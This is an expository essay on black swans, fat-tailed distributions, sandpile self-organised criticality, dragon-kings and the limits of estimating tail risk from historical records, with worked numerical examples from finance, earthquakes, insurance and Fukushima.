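# Black swan risks and tail events in systems no one fully understands

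## What makes an event a black swan

A black swan is a rare event of great consequence that the people exposed to it did not expect and could explain only after it happened. Europeans had seen only white swans, and they used "black swan" to mean something that does not exist, until Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia in 1697. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, applied the term to surprises in finance and history. Writers have since applied it to bank failures, pandemics, terrorist attacks and, more recently, failures of AI systems. In all these fields, people can watch a system for years and learn roughly how it normally behaves, yet still know very little about the worst it can do.

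Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defined a black swan by three attributes. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. And people invent explanations for it afterwards that make it look predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914 and what followed, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the internet and the market crash of 1987. The third attribute describes people's reaction more than the event itself. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, had earlier attributed this reaction to hindsight bias. People remember the past as a compressed story that makes the surprise look less random than it was, and they learn too little from it.

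The second edition of the book, from 2010, keeps the three attributes almost word for word. The changes are in the footnotes, which appear in the *Prologue* on Taleb's website, Fooled by Randomness. One extends the term, by symmetry, to cases where something everyone expects fails to happen. Another distinguishes his subject from the philosophical problem of induction, which concerns whether an exception to a rule is possible. Taleb is concerned with how much exceptional events contribute to the total. The most important footnote for the definition describes the black swan as a result of limited or distorted knowledge and "not an objective phenomenon". Taleb writes that the most severe mistake his readers make is to look for a black swan that is the same for all observers. For example, he says the attacks of September 11, 2001, were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators.

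### Tails, risk and uncertainty

How much exceptional events matter depends on the tail, the part of a probability distribution that covers the most extreme outcomes. Height and wealth have very different tails. Height has a thin tail, which means that extreme values quickly become very rare. If men average 1.75 metres with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the bell curve puts about one man in 60 above 1.90 metres and about one in 3.5 million above 2.10. Adding the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, to a thousand people of ordinary height would raise their average by about a millimetre.

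Wealth behaves differently. If the thousand people own $100,000 each on average and a person with $100 billion walks in, the average jumps to about $100 million, and the newcomer holds 99.9% of all the wealth in the hall. Wealth has a fat tail, one that thins out so slowly that a few extreme outcomes can dominate the total or the average. Many such tails roughly follow a power law, in which doubling the size always cuts the probability by the same factor. Measuring a thousand heights is enough to estimate the average height closely, but someone who samples a thousand fortunes in that hall and misses the billionaire underestimates the average by a factor of a thousand.

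Still, a fat tail and a black swan are different things. Someone who knows how wealth is distributed is not astonished to meet a billionaire, and a lottery has an extreme outcome whose odds anyone can work out exactly. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where the chances can be measured, as with dice, from "uncertainty", where nobody can assign a well-founded probability. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty.

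Knight did not specify whether people facing uncertainty know which events are possible. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, divides his category in two on this basis. A "known unknown" is an event that people know is possible but whose odds they don't know. If people don't know that an event is possible, it is an "unknown unknown", and they never consider its odds.

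Lists of this sort are hardest to keep complete for complex systems, in which many parts interact, often nonlinearly, to produce behaviour that nobody can infer from the parts. Barth and Schreft use a narrower notion, the complex adaptive system. This is a large network whose nodes and links change as a result of their own interactions, with feedback that can amplify a shock. They point out that quantum mechanics is complex too, but its laws do not change, and physicists eventually worked them out. A complex adaptive system, by contrast, has begun to work differently by the time someone has learned how it works. Barth and Schreft put modern finance in this class and argue that shocks there are more likely to arrive as black swans. It is less clear whether a snow slope belongs in the class, because the snowpack changes with every storm but does not respond to avalanche forecasts.

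### Whose surprise?

Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows, and Taleb's best-known argument for this is the story of the turkey. A butcher feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days, and every meal adds to the evidence that humans are kind to turkeys. Suppose the turkey estimates its risk with Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for someone who starts with no other information. After n good days in a row, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next day will be good. After 1,000 days, the turkey would put the chance of a bad day tomorrow at 1 in 1,002, its lowest estimate so far. The butcher, who plans to slaughter the turkey tomorrow, puts the same chance close to 1.

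The turkey's forecast differs from the butcher's only because they know different things. The example involves no fat tail and no randomness that matters. Taleb therefore advises people to avoid being the turkey by finding out where they are exposed, so that events that would have been black swans to them become foreseeable.

A black swan requires both a system that can produce a large outcome and an observer who doesn't expect it. A turkey that is fed every day may not expect to be slaughtered, but its ignorance would be harmless on a farm that didn't slaughter turkeys. The system also affects what observers expect. When outcomes have a fat-tailed distribution, most samples don't include the largest ones, and when a system adapts, old models of it become wrong. Complex systems can therefore both produce extreme events and make them hard for observers to anticipate. Whether a given event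 was a black swan still depends on whose expectations are considered.

Barth and Schreft would like a definition of black swans that doesn't depend on an observer. They see a contradiction in Taleb's wording. Calling an event rare requires a distribution that gives it a low probability, which means already knowing that it can happen. A storm that comes once in a hundred years is in this sense well understood. They therefore drop rarity and define black swans as unknown unknowns with very large and widespread effects. Grey swans are known unknowns with such effects, white swans are infrequent but well-understood events of large impact, and anything with small effects is a duck. The classification changes with experience. The first financial crisis was a black swan, later ones of the same class were grey, and after enough study some become white. Barth and Schreft also have a practical motive.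 Regulators who think of black swans as hundred-year storms will invest in better prediction, while regulators who think of them as unknowable will invest in a financial system that can withstand any kind of shock.

The practical point is a good one, but the definition still depends partly on the observer. Barth and Schreft replace a person's expectations with the "common wisdom", which is also somebody's knowledge, without making clear whose. For example, they list the atomic bomb of 1945 as a black swan, although the people who built it had expected it to work. They also list Covid-19. Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, follows Taleb in using "black swan" for unknown unknowns, yet the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, writing in Prospect, denied that the pandemic was one. In their book on radical uncertainty, finished the year before, they had told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus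 that did not yet exist. Barth and Schreft report that Taleb himself called the pandemic a white swan, and other writers called it a grey one.

The test for classifying events after they happen does not help much here. Its five criteria are government intervention, news coverage, coordination between jurisdictions, adaptation by firms and interest from legislators. These all measure how strongly society reacted, which is better evidence of damage than of surprise.

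### Sorting by what people knew

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management* (2015), Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, defines a black swan as a surprising extreme event relative to one's knowledge or beliefs. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on the observer. Aven distinguishes three ways to be surprised.

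- Nobody knew that such an event could happen. The arrival of AIDS is a plausible case.
- The analysts did not know, but others did. September 11 fits, with the hijackers as the others.
- The analysts knew of the possibility and judged its probability negligible, so that in practice they did not believe in it. Barth and Schreft supply an example from before the crisis of 2008: firms sold insurance on mortgage bonds on the assumption that house prices could not fall in many American states at once.

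The scheme is useful because each type of ignorance has a different remedy. When analysts don't know something that others know, they can ask around. When they have dismissed a known possibility as too unlikely, a colleague can recheck the assumptions behind the low probability. They have to rely on general robustness only for events that nobody had conceived of. The oil industry adopted the scheme for this reason. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, uses the term to get crews and planners to look for events that they had not thought of, had ignored or had considered unrealistic.

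A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event of a known kind that people neglected or judged too unlikely to matter. Usage varies. *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from GARP, a professional body for risk managers, quotes a passage in which Taleb describes grey swans as "modelable extreme events" and keeps "black swan" for the unknown unknowns. His definition of a black swan is stricter than Aven's, and it has the advantage that people who neglected a warning can't use the same excuse as people who faced something truly new.

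Many so-called black swans were probably grey, meaning that people could have foreseen them. Thekdi and Aven (2023) reviewed past disasters in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history* and concluded that hindsight suggests many were foreseeable. Their reliance on hindsight calls for some caution because, according to Taleb's third attribute, people will reach this conclusion about every disaster, foreseeable or not. A precursor is stronger evidence that an event was foreseeable if someone recorded it and saw its relevance beforehand.

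Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who teaches engineering risk analysis at Stanford, thinks the black swan metaphor has done harm. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), she argues that firms and governments have used both images as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything about the risk. She uses "black swan" for epistemic uncertainty, a lack of fundamental knowledge, and "perfect storm" for aleatory uncertainty, or randomness, where several known factors happen to coincide and together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

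She considers true black swans extremely rare. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), a Stanford release about her work, gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. Perfect storms are more common, and failing to prepare for them is much harder to excuse, because people have observed their components and how one makes another more likely, even though the combination may never have occurred.

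Dependence between failures can make them much more likely to coincide. If three failures each occur in one year out of ten and are independent, all three coincide on average once in 1,000 years. But if the second occurs in half of the years when the first does, and the third in 80% of the years when both of the others do, the joint probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or once in 25 years. An analyst who overlooked these connections would underestimate the probability by a factor of forty, and might well call the event a black swan afterwards even though every part of it was familiar.

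### Black swans in a world that does not change

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, that people can encounter black swans even in an unchanging environment if they misjudge how bad an event is and how likely it is. Many other explanations attribute black swans to a changing world, such as a market that has changed so much that old data no longer describes it.

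Lee and colleagues set this out in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step, an agent in some state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), which is negative for a loss, and moves to a new state with a certain probability. The process is stationary if the rewards and probabilities never change. Lee and colleagues then assume that the agent sees this world through two distorting functions, whose shapes they borrow from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gambles. The first function, u, distorts values. It makes small losses look larger than they are, but it flattens as losses grow, so a very large loss can look smaller than it is. The second function, w, distorts probabilities.

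A state and action together form what they call an S-black swan (S for stationary) if two conditions hold:

1. R(s, a) − u(R(s, a)) < −C, where C is a large positive constant. The true loss is worse than the perceived loss by more than C.
2. The true probability of reaching s and taking a lies between zero and a small number ε, yet it adds nothing to the total once w has distorted it. The agent perceives the event as impossible.

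In a hypothetical example, an action loses the agent 1,000 units, the agent perceives a loss of 100, and C is 500. The difference is −900, which is below −500, so the first condition holds. If the event happens once in 1,000 steps and the agent assigns it zero probability, the second condition also holds. The agent then loses an average of one unit per step that it does not expect to lose.

Distortion does not always lead to bad choices. Lee and colleagues show that in a problem with a single step, the best action stays the same because u changes the sizes of the rewards but not their ranking. With three states and two steps, distorted probabilities alone can change the best policy. Their main theorem concerns learning. As experience accumulates, the agent's estimates converge on the true values of the world as the agent perceives it. But under certain conditions, the gap between that perceived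 world and the real one has a lower bound above zero. More data cannot close the gap, because the agent perceives the new data with the same distortion. The bound rises with how much losses are distorted and with the minimum probability of the overlooked events.

This definition is close to a mathematical version of the turkey example. It depends on both the world (the true probability) and the agent (the functions u and w), and if the agent's perception is accurate enough, the set of S-black swans is empty. However, if the agent cannot conceive of a state, Lee and colleagues add it to the agent's model with probability zero. The formalism therefore does not distinguish an event the agent never imagined from one the agent dismissed. Aven's scheme does distinguish them, and they need different remedies.

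Their real-world example is also weaker than the mathematics. They describe Lehman Brothers' 2008 bankruptcy as a case in which, over 72 hours, only investors' perception of the bank changed. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence and loses its funding when that confidence goes. The perception was therefore part of the environment, so the environment did change.

*Position* (2025), which urges AI safety researchers to design for shocks, uses similar distortion functions but a looser definition. It defines a black swan as a large "robustness gap", meaning that a policy that looks nearly optimal in the believed model has a very different value in the real world. This definition does not require the event to be rare, so a crude model's frequent failures could qualify.

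### Can a black swan have a probability?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would still assign a probability to a black swan. The black swan entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, argues that the label does not prevent this, because a decision that depends on how plausible the event is amounts to assigning a probability. Suppose protection against a loss L costs c, the loss has probability p, and the buyer cares only about the average outcome. Buying protection is worthwhile if p × L > c, that is, if p > c/L. Someone who declines to spend $1,000 on full protection against a $1 million loss is acting as if the probability were below 1 in 1,000, even if they say nobody can know the odds.

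Kay replies that the argument assumes someone has already thought of the event. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the odds of its invention: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." A Bayesian can still set aside some probability, say 2%, for "something not on my list", which is coherent and may be wise. But that probability isn't attached to any described event, so there is no L to put into the inequality and no way to choose between a higher sea wall and a larger cash buffer.

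For events that people can describe, the Bayesian objection seems right, but the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association insists on a qualification. A probability of 0.50 for heads and a probability of 0.50 for a terrorist attack rest on very different evidence, and anyone who looks only at the number loses that information. The difference affects how much new evidence changes the probability. If a coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, three more heads in a row move a Bayesian who began with no opinion from 0.50 to about 0.501. For a process with no record, the same rule also starts at 0.50, but three occurrences in a row raise the probability to 0.80.

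Paté-Cornell accepts that the standard axioms of rational choice require a single Bayesian probability, but adds that a decision-maker may reasonably be averse to ambiguity, preferring known odds to unknown ones. Calling an event a black swan is therefore not a good reason to avoid estimating its probability. How far to trust such an estimate for tail events is a separate dispute.

The word "black swan" alone, then, settles very little about a particular disaster. Anyone who wants to apply it to an avalanche, a market crash or a misbehaving AI model has three questions to answer:

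1. Was this kind of event in anyone's model?
2. Was its probability badly underestimated?
3. Who could have known?

Many people's models included tsunamis before one struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. In *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management*, Paté-Cornell faults the designers for ignoring earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had sent similar waves ashore. Two such waves in the eleven centuries before the plant was designed give a rate of roughly one every 550 years, or about a 7% chance over a forty-year working life. That estimate is crude because it rests on two events, but 7% is far more than anyone would knowingly accept for a nuclear plant. The designers could have consulted the records and asked for a higher wall, though perhaps few engineers in the 1960s would have treated a report from the year 869 as a design input.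 People living nearby, who had no part in the design, had far less chance of knowing about the risk.

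## How complex systems generate extreme events

The old records at Fukushima showed that large waves had struck the coast before, but not why a system whose events are mostly small sometimes produces an enormous one. In many complex systems, a tiny disturbance can start an event of almost any size, depending on the state of the system when the disturbance arrives. A disaster may therefore not have the equally large cause that people tend to look for.

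### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, described the best-known model of this kind, a pile of sand simulated on a computer. In its usual form, the pile is a square grid that changes by a simple rule:

1. Drop one grain on a randomly chosen square.
2. If a square holds four grains or more, it topples. It loses four grains, and each of its four neighbours gains one. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear.
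3. Repeat step 2 until every square holds fewer than four grains. All the topplings that follow from one dropped grain make up one avalanche.
4. Drop the next grain.

On a three-by-three grid with three grains on every square, adding one grain to the central square makes it topple. This brings its four neighbours to four grains each, so they topple too. By the time the pile settles, there have been ten topplings, and 12 of the 28 grains have fallen off the edge. If the outer eight squares had held two grains each, the same extra grain would have caused one toppling and no losses.

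The pile reaches this sensitive state by itself. While it is low, avalanches stop early, few grains reach the edge, and the pile grows. When it is high, avalanches run to the edge and remove grains. The pile settles where gains and losses balance, and there each toppling triggers, on average, close to one more. Bak and his co-authors called this self-organised criticality. In physics, a critical point is the boundary between two regimes, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. The sandpile is "self-organised" because it reaches its critical point without anyone adjusting it, as someone must adjust the temperature of a magnet.

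Avalanches in this state have no typical size. Grains can leave only at the edge, and on average they spread like random walkers, which need a number of steps proportional to L² to leave a grid L squares wide. In the balanced state, one grain leaves on average for every grain that arrives, so the average number of topplings per dropped grain also grows as L². Many grains cause no toppling, so some avalanches must be very large to produce that average.

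This argument explains why sizes vary widely but not the exact shape of their distribution, which Bak and colleagues found by simulation. On a 50 by 50 grid, they counted how many squares each disturbance affected. They plotted frequency against size on logarithmic axes and got a straight line over a hundredfold range of sizes, which represents a power law. The curve fell away from the line at the largest sizes, and runs on grids of different sizes confirmed that the grid's size caused this.

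*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) presents later simulations in which the size limit for large avalanches grows roughly as the grid's side length to the power 2.8. Doubling the side therefore allows avalanches with about seven times as many topplings. Small avalanches in the same data follow different exponents, so the textbook claim that sandpile avalanches follow one power law is a simplification.

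Mathematicians have proved less than the simulations suggest. *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (Bou-Rabee, 2026) proves that an avalanche on an infinite flat grid stops with probability 1, which had been an open question for two decades. The paper's upper limit on the chance of a far-reaching avalanche shrinks with distance much more slowly than a power law would. Physicists predicted in 1996 that the chance of an avalanche covering exactly n squares falls as n^(−5/4), which would mean that quadrupling a distance halves the chance of reaching it. But they assumed that the successive waves of an avalanche fit inside one another, which is not always true.

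### Power laws and the tail exponent

For an outcome X with a power-law tail, the survival function, which is the probability that X exceeds a given size x, is

P(X > x) = (x / x₀)^(−α), for x above x₀,

where x₀ is the size at which the tail begins and α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the probability by 2^α, so a lower α leaves more weight in the extremes. Physicists often quote the exponent for outcomes of exactly size x, which is α + 1. The predicted 5/4 for the sandpile therefore corresponds to an α of only 1/4.

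*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), by the physicist Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich, gives a tail exponent of about 3 for daily movements of the Dow Jones index between 1896 and 2000. The table compares a power law with that exponent to a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. Both give the same chance of a daily loss above 2%.

| Daily loss above | Gaussian | Power law, α = 3 |
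|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 day in 44 | 1 day in 44 |
| 4% | 1 day in 32,000 | 1 day in 350 |
| 8% | 1 day in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 day in 2,800 |

With 250 trading days a year, the power law implies a loss above 8% about once every 11 years, while the Gaussian implies one about every 6 trillion years. The two curves are very hard to tell apart using data from ordinary days alone.

Many natural systems have much lower exponents. Sornette lists about 2/3 for the energy of Californian earthquakes, 0.3 to 0.5 for the area of forest fires and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of a real record tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. No physical system can sustain this indefinitely. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) points out that an unlimited power law for earthquakes would eventually require ruptures longer than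 the Earth. The tail must bend down somewhere, as it does at the edge of the sandpile, but the data may not show where.

### Growth and cascades

Fat tails also arise without avalanches. Suppose 1,024 firms start at the same size, and each year every firm has an equal chance of doubling or halving. After ten years, one firm on average has doubled every time. It is 1,024 times its original size and accounts for about 11% of the total, while the typical firm is no larger than when it started. That firm had no special advantage; it grew so large because chance gains multiplied. If the gains had added up instead, firm sizes would roughly follow a bell curve.

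Random multiplicative growth alone gives a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve and which can look like a power law over a limited range. Births and deaths can turn it into a true power law. In the simplest case, firms start at size 1, grow at a constant rate g and close at a rate δ, and new firms replace those that close. The share of living firms older than t is then e^(−δt). A firm reaches size x at age ln(x)/g, so the share of firms larger than x is x^(−δ/g), a power law with exponent α = δ/g. Random growth makes the formula more complicated, but the mechanism is much the same. A standard application is city sizes, for which Sornette gives an exponent close to 1 in many countries.

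In a network, one failure can cause others, as when a power line trips and its load shifts to its neighbours. If each failure causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) failures. This average is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. In the simplest models, cascade sizes at R = 1 follow a power law with α = 1/2. Above 1, a single failure has a substantial chance of spreading through much of the network. The sandpile stays near R = 1 without outside tuning, but nothing guarantees that a power grid or a banking system does.

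Experiments on brain tissue have produced all of these regimes. Sornette and Ouillon describe work on slices of cortex in which the sizes of bursts of firing neurons followed a power law while excitation and inhibition were balanced. When researchers slightly reduced excitation with a drug, large bursts became much rarer and the tail thinned to an exponential. When they slightly reduced inhibition, a separate group of very large bursts appeared.

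Optimization can also produce fat tails. Marković and Gros discuss "highly optimized tolerance", the idea that engineering or natural selection can produce power laws without any critical point, by making a system perform well under the uncertainties it faces. A power law on a graph is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it.

### Dragon-kings

Sornette calls an extreme event a "dragon-king" if it is larger than the fitted tail of its system predicts and a distinct mechanism produces it. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes far exceed what the power law for their subjects' wealth predicts, and "dragon" to an animal of a different kind. Sornette argues that many of the largest events are dragon-kings and presents cases from six fields, including city sizes, turbulence, epilepsy and finance. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the distribution of other French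 cities predicts, which he attributes to centuries of centralised government.

A composite material under stress emits sounds as small cracks form, and the energies of these sounds follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than any earlier crack. The mechanism is positive feedback, in which damage weakens the material and so causes more damage.

In Sornette's general explanation, parts of a system that differ a lot and influence one another weakly release stress at different times, in events of all sizes. If the parts are similar and strongly connected, they tend to release it together, and events as large as the whole system appear. In one experiment he describes, nine rats received low doses of a seizure-inducing drug, and the energies of their seizures followed a power law. Nineteen others received the highest doses they could tolerate, and their seizures also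 followed a power law, but with an excess of large seizures of a characteristic size. This is stronger evidence than the position of Paris on a graph, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause themselves.

If a separate mechanism builds up before the event, people may be able to detect it. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuates more widely. Engineers have recorded the sounds that carbon-composite rocket pressure tanks make under increasing load and used the accelerating pattern to estimate when a tank would fail. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry uses this method routinely. He has also tried to predict the end of financial bubbles from price patterns, but this work is far more contested.

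Sandpile avalanches show no such pattern. A large avalanche starts with one grain, like a small one, and becomes large only because it happens not to stop. Records of past avalanches can therefore show how often large ones occur but not when the next will happen. If earthquakes or market crashes work this way, money spent looking for precursors would be better spent on stronger buildings or larger reserves. If they are dragon-kings, monitoring could save lives or money. Sornette and Ouillon call the sandpile view dangerous because it treats catastrophes as pure surprises, for which nobody can be held responsible. Paté-Cornell similarly complained that black swans are used as an excuse.

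The sandpile's avalanches are unpredictable only to observers who don't know how many grains are on each square. Once a grain has landed, the rule determines everything that follows, so someone with an exact count could work out the size of the avalanche before it began. Nobody can make the equivalent count for a geological fault, and in the model an error of a single grain can change the predicted size.

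### Testing for departures from a power law

An event that lies beyond the fitted line may have its own cause, or it may be due to chance. Under a power law, the probability that the largest event in a sample is more than r times the size of the second largest is r^(−α). For earthquake energies, with α = 2/3, the largest is more than ten times the second largest in about 22% of samples, even with no special mechanism.

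Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, proposed a simple test to separate the two:

1. Rank the n observations by size and fit a power law to those between the top 10% and the top 1%. The top 1% stay out of the fit because a few extreme values could distort it.
2. Extend the fitted line to the largest sizes. For each size, the line gives the share p of observations that should be larger.
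3. Calculate the range in which the actual share should fall 95% of the time, which is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).
4. Treat observations outside this range as possible dragon-kings.

For example, with 1,000 observations and p = 0.004, the line predicts four events above the chosen size. The range runs from 0.0001 to 0.0079, so only counts from one to seven are compatible with the power law.

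Janczura and Weron applied the test to insured losses from American catastrophes, drawdowns in the Nasdaq stock index (falls from a local peak to the next low) and changes in electricity prices. For the drawdowns, they replaced the power law with a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail and which Sornette had used for the same kind of data. In the table, "pass" means that the largest observations did not depart significantly from the fitted curve.

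| Data | Fitted curve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US catastrophe losses, 1990–2004 | Power law, α = 0.97 | Pass |
| Nasdaq drawdowns, 1971–2000 | Stretched exponential | Pass |
| German electricity prices, 2007–2009 | Power law | Pass at peak hours, fail at some night hours |
| New South Wales electricity prices, 2007–2009 | Power law | Fail at nearly all daytime hours |

The three largest catastrophe losses came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of September 11, and all three fit the power law. German electricity prices failed to fit it because of extreme negative prices, possibly on windy nights with little demand. A plausible mechanism amplifies price swings in electricity markets generally. Buyers cannot store power, and some routinely bid the maximum allowed price because everyone pays only the market-clearing price. When cheap generating capacity runs short,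 the price can jump a hundredfold within hours.

The Nasdaq result depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. When Janczura and Weron fitted the stretched exponential to all 1,543 drawdowns, as Sornette and a colleague had done earlier, nearly all of the largest 10% fell outside the range. They concluded that a fatter-tailed curve would describe the data better, and that whether a drawdown counts as a dragon-king depends on the chosen model. Sornette and Ouillon replied that the full data show two regimes, with the largest 10% forming a separate group that reflects a different mechanism. They were therefore not surprised that there are no outliers when the curve is fitted to that group.

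The reply has a point, since fitting a curve to data that include the suspected outliers can hide them. But it also applies the term "dragon-king" too broadly. Counting a tenth of 1,543 drawdowns in 29 years as dragon-kings gives about five a year, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of great crashes. A bend in the distribution doesn't demonstrate a second mechanism either, because the original curve may have been the wrong one.

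Passing the test is also weak evidence for a power law. Janczura and Weron ran it on samples simulated from a stretched exponential distribution, which should fail. When each sample had 5,000 observations, 96.5% of them failed. With 1,000 observations, only 6.1% failed, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Their real data sets had about 500 to 1,500 observations.

Aschwanden (2021), in *Finite System-Size Effects in Self-Organized Criticality Systems*, fitted three curves to 24 data sets, most of them on solar and stellar flares. A plain power law fit best for six, a power law with an upper cutoff for four, and a curve with an additional component for extreme events for eight. He links the additional component to dragon-kings, but his formula by construction never rises above the plain power law. It describes events that the cutoff does not suppress, which is a weaker claim than Sornette's.

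### Expected in kind but not in time

If a system's power law is known, a huge event is at most a grey swan, because people know that such events can happen. Planners can ask how strong a dam has to be to survive one, but they still don't know when it will come. If an event occurs once a century on average and independently of the past, the chance of one next year is about 1%, whether the last one happened a year ago or 150 years ago.

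A precursor would improve on that, though often by less than people hope. Suppose a warning sign appears before 80% of such events but also in 2% of quiet months. After a warning, the chance of the event in the coming month rises from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 30. An increase that large may justify inspecting a dam or drawing up evacuation plans. But about 30 warnings would be false for each correct one, so few towns would evacuate every time.

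Researchers have to check for precursors in each system separately, and the size distribution alone cannot show whether they exist. The evidence for them is good in breaking materials, where researchers understand the feedback and can repeat the experiment in a laboratory. Sornette and Ouillon report that the largest landslides, wildfires and volcanic eruptions seem to lie on or below the power law of the smaller ones, and they acknowledge that there is no irrefutable evidence of dragon-kings among earthquakes. Janczura and Weron call the claim of predictability controversial, but they mention work suggesting that electricity price spikes are partly predictable from information about spare generating capacity. That information describes the current state of the system, much like a count of the grains in the sandpile, and most market participants can't get it.

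Relying on a dragon-king that may not exist can also do harm. Some seismologists believe that each large fault has a "characteristic" earthquake, one of a typical largest size that occurs more often than the power law predicts. Sornette and Ouillon treat this as the seismic version of the dragon-king. The official hazard calculations for Japan's Tohoku region still relied on this idea in 2011, although tests had contradicted it for years. Under those calculations, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake there was essentially impossible, but one struck that March, and its tsunami went over the seawall at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

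## What past records and models can say about the tail

The hazard calculations for Tohoku went wrong because they relied on a mistaken theory of how faults behave. Planners who distrust such theories can use the historical record instead, counting how often large events have happened and averaging the damage. With a fat tail, this usually underestimates the risk, because much of the damage comes from events too rare to have appeared in the record yet.

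### Averages that miss the largest events

Suppose losses from some hazard are never below $1 million and follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1. The true average of a power law that starts at x₀ is x₀ × α/(α − 1), which here is $11 million. About 93% of losses are smaller than this. Losses above $1 billion account for half of the true average, although only about one loss in 2,000 is that large.

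There is a 95% chance that an insurer's record of 100 losses includes none above $1 billion. In that case, the expected average of the record is $5.5 million, half the true figure. If the record does include one, its average is too high, because a single $1 billion loss adds $10 million to the average of 100 losses. These errors would cancel out across many insurers, but each insurer has only its own record, and most would charge too little.

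More data makes an average more accurate, but slowly when the tail is heavy. For thin-tailed data, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many observations halve it. When the tail exponent α lies between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)). Halving it takes 8 times as many observations at α = 1.5, 32 times as many at α = 1.25 and about 2,000 times as many at α = 1.1.

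Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calculated how many fat-tailed observations are needed for an average as reliable as one from 30 Gaussian observations. He used stable distributions, which sums of fat-tailed variables approach as more variables are added.

| Tail exponent | Fat tails on both sides | Fat tail on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 75 | 79 |
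| 1.5 | 567 | 737 |
| 1.25 | 575,000 | 1.9 million |
| 1.125 | 6 trillion | 186 trillion |

For the "80/20" rule, under which 20% of the people own 80% of the land, he puts the number at about 100 billion, which is more than any record of wars, floods or fortunes could contain.

The problem eases quickly as α rises. Figures in *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) imply that, for a one-sided power law with α = 3, an average of about 60 observations is as reliable as an average of 30 Gaussian ones. (The paper gives 543, but that number comes from a shortcut formula that does not follow from the paper's own definition.) So averages can still be useful when the exponent is like the Dow's.

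When the tail is very fat, Taleb recommends estimating α from all the large observations and then using the formula to calculate the average. This calculated average includes the contribution of events too large and rare to have occurred. He and Pasquale Cirillo applied the method to deaths in wars, rescaled to make different centuries comparable. For wars above 10,000 deaths, the average in the record was about 9 million, while the fitted tail implied about 31 million.

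That is probably closer to the truth than the plain average, but the formula is very sensitive when α is near 1. In the insurance example, an estimate of 1.2 gives an average loss of $6 million, and 1.05 gives $21 million. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. With 100 losses, the standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√n = 0.11, so the insurer could get any of these estimates. It would need about 10,000 losses to narrow the average to between about $9 million and $14 million.

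The largest event on record is no safer a guide to future extremes than the average is. Taleb gives the example of flood defenses built to withstand the worst flood so far. That flood was worse than any before it, so defenses built by the same method before it came would have been too low. If the river does not change, the worst flood of the next 100 years has an even chance of exceeding the worst of the last 100.

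How far a new record is likely to exceed the old one depends on how heavy the tail is. For the insurance losses, the chance is about one in three that the largest of the next 100 will be more than double the largest of the last 100. The chance of a similar jump in the heights of men is negligible.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

When the record contains no bad event, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk. After n independent trials without a failure, the probability of failure per trial is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

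The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make such a record very unlikely. The 95% bound is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials without a failure, gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

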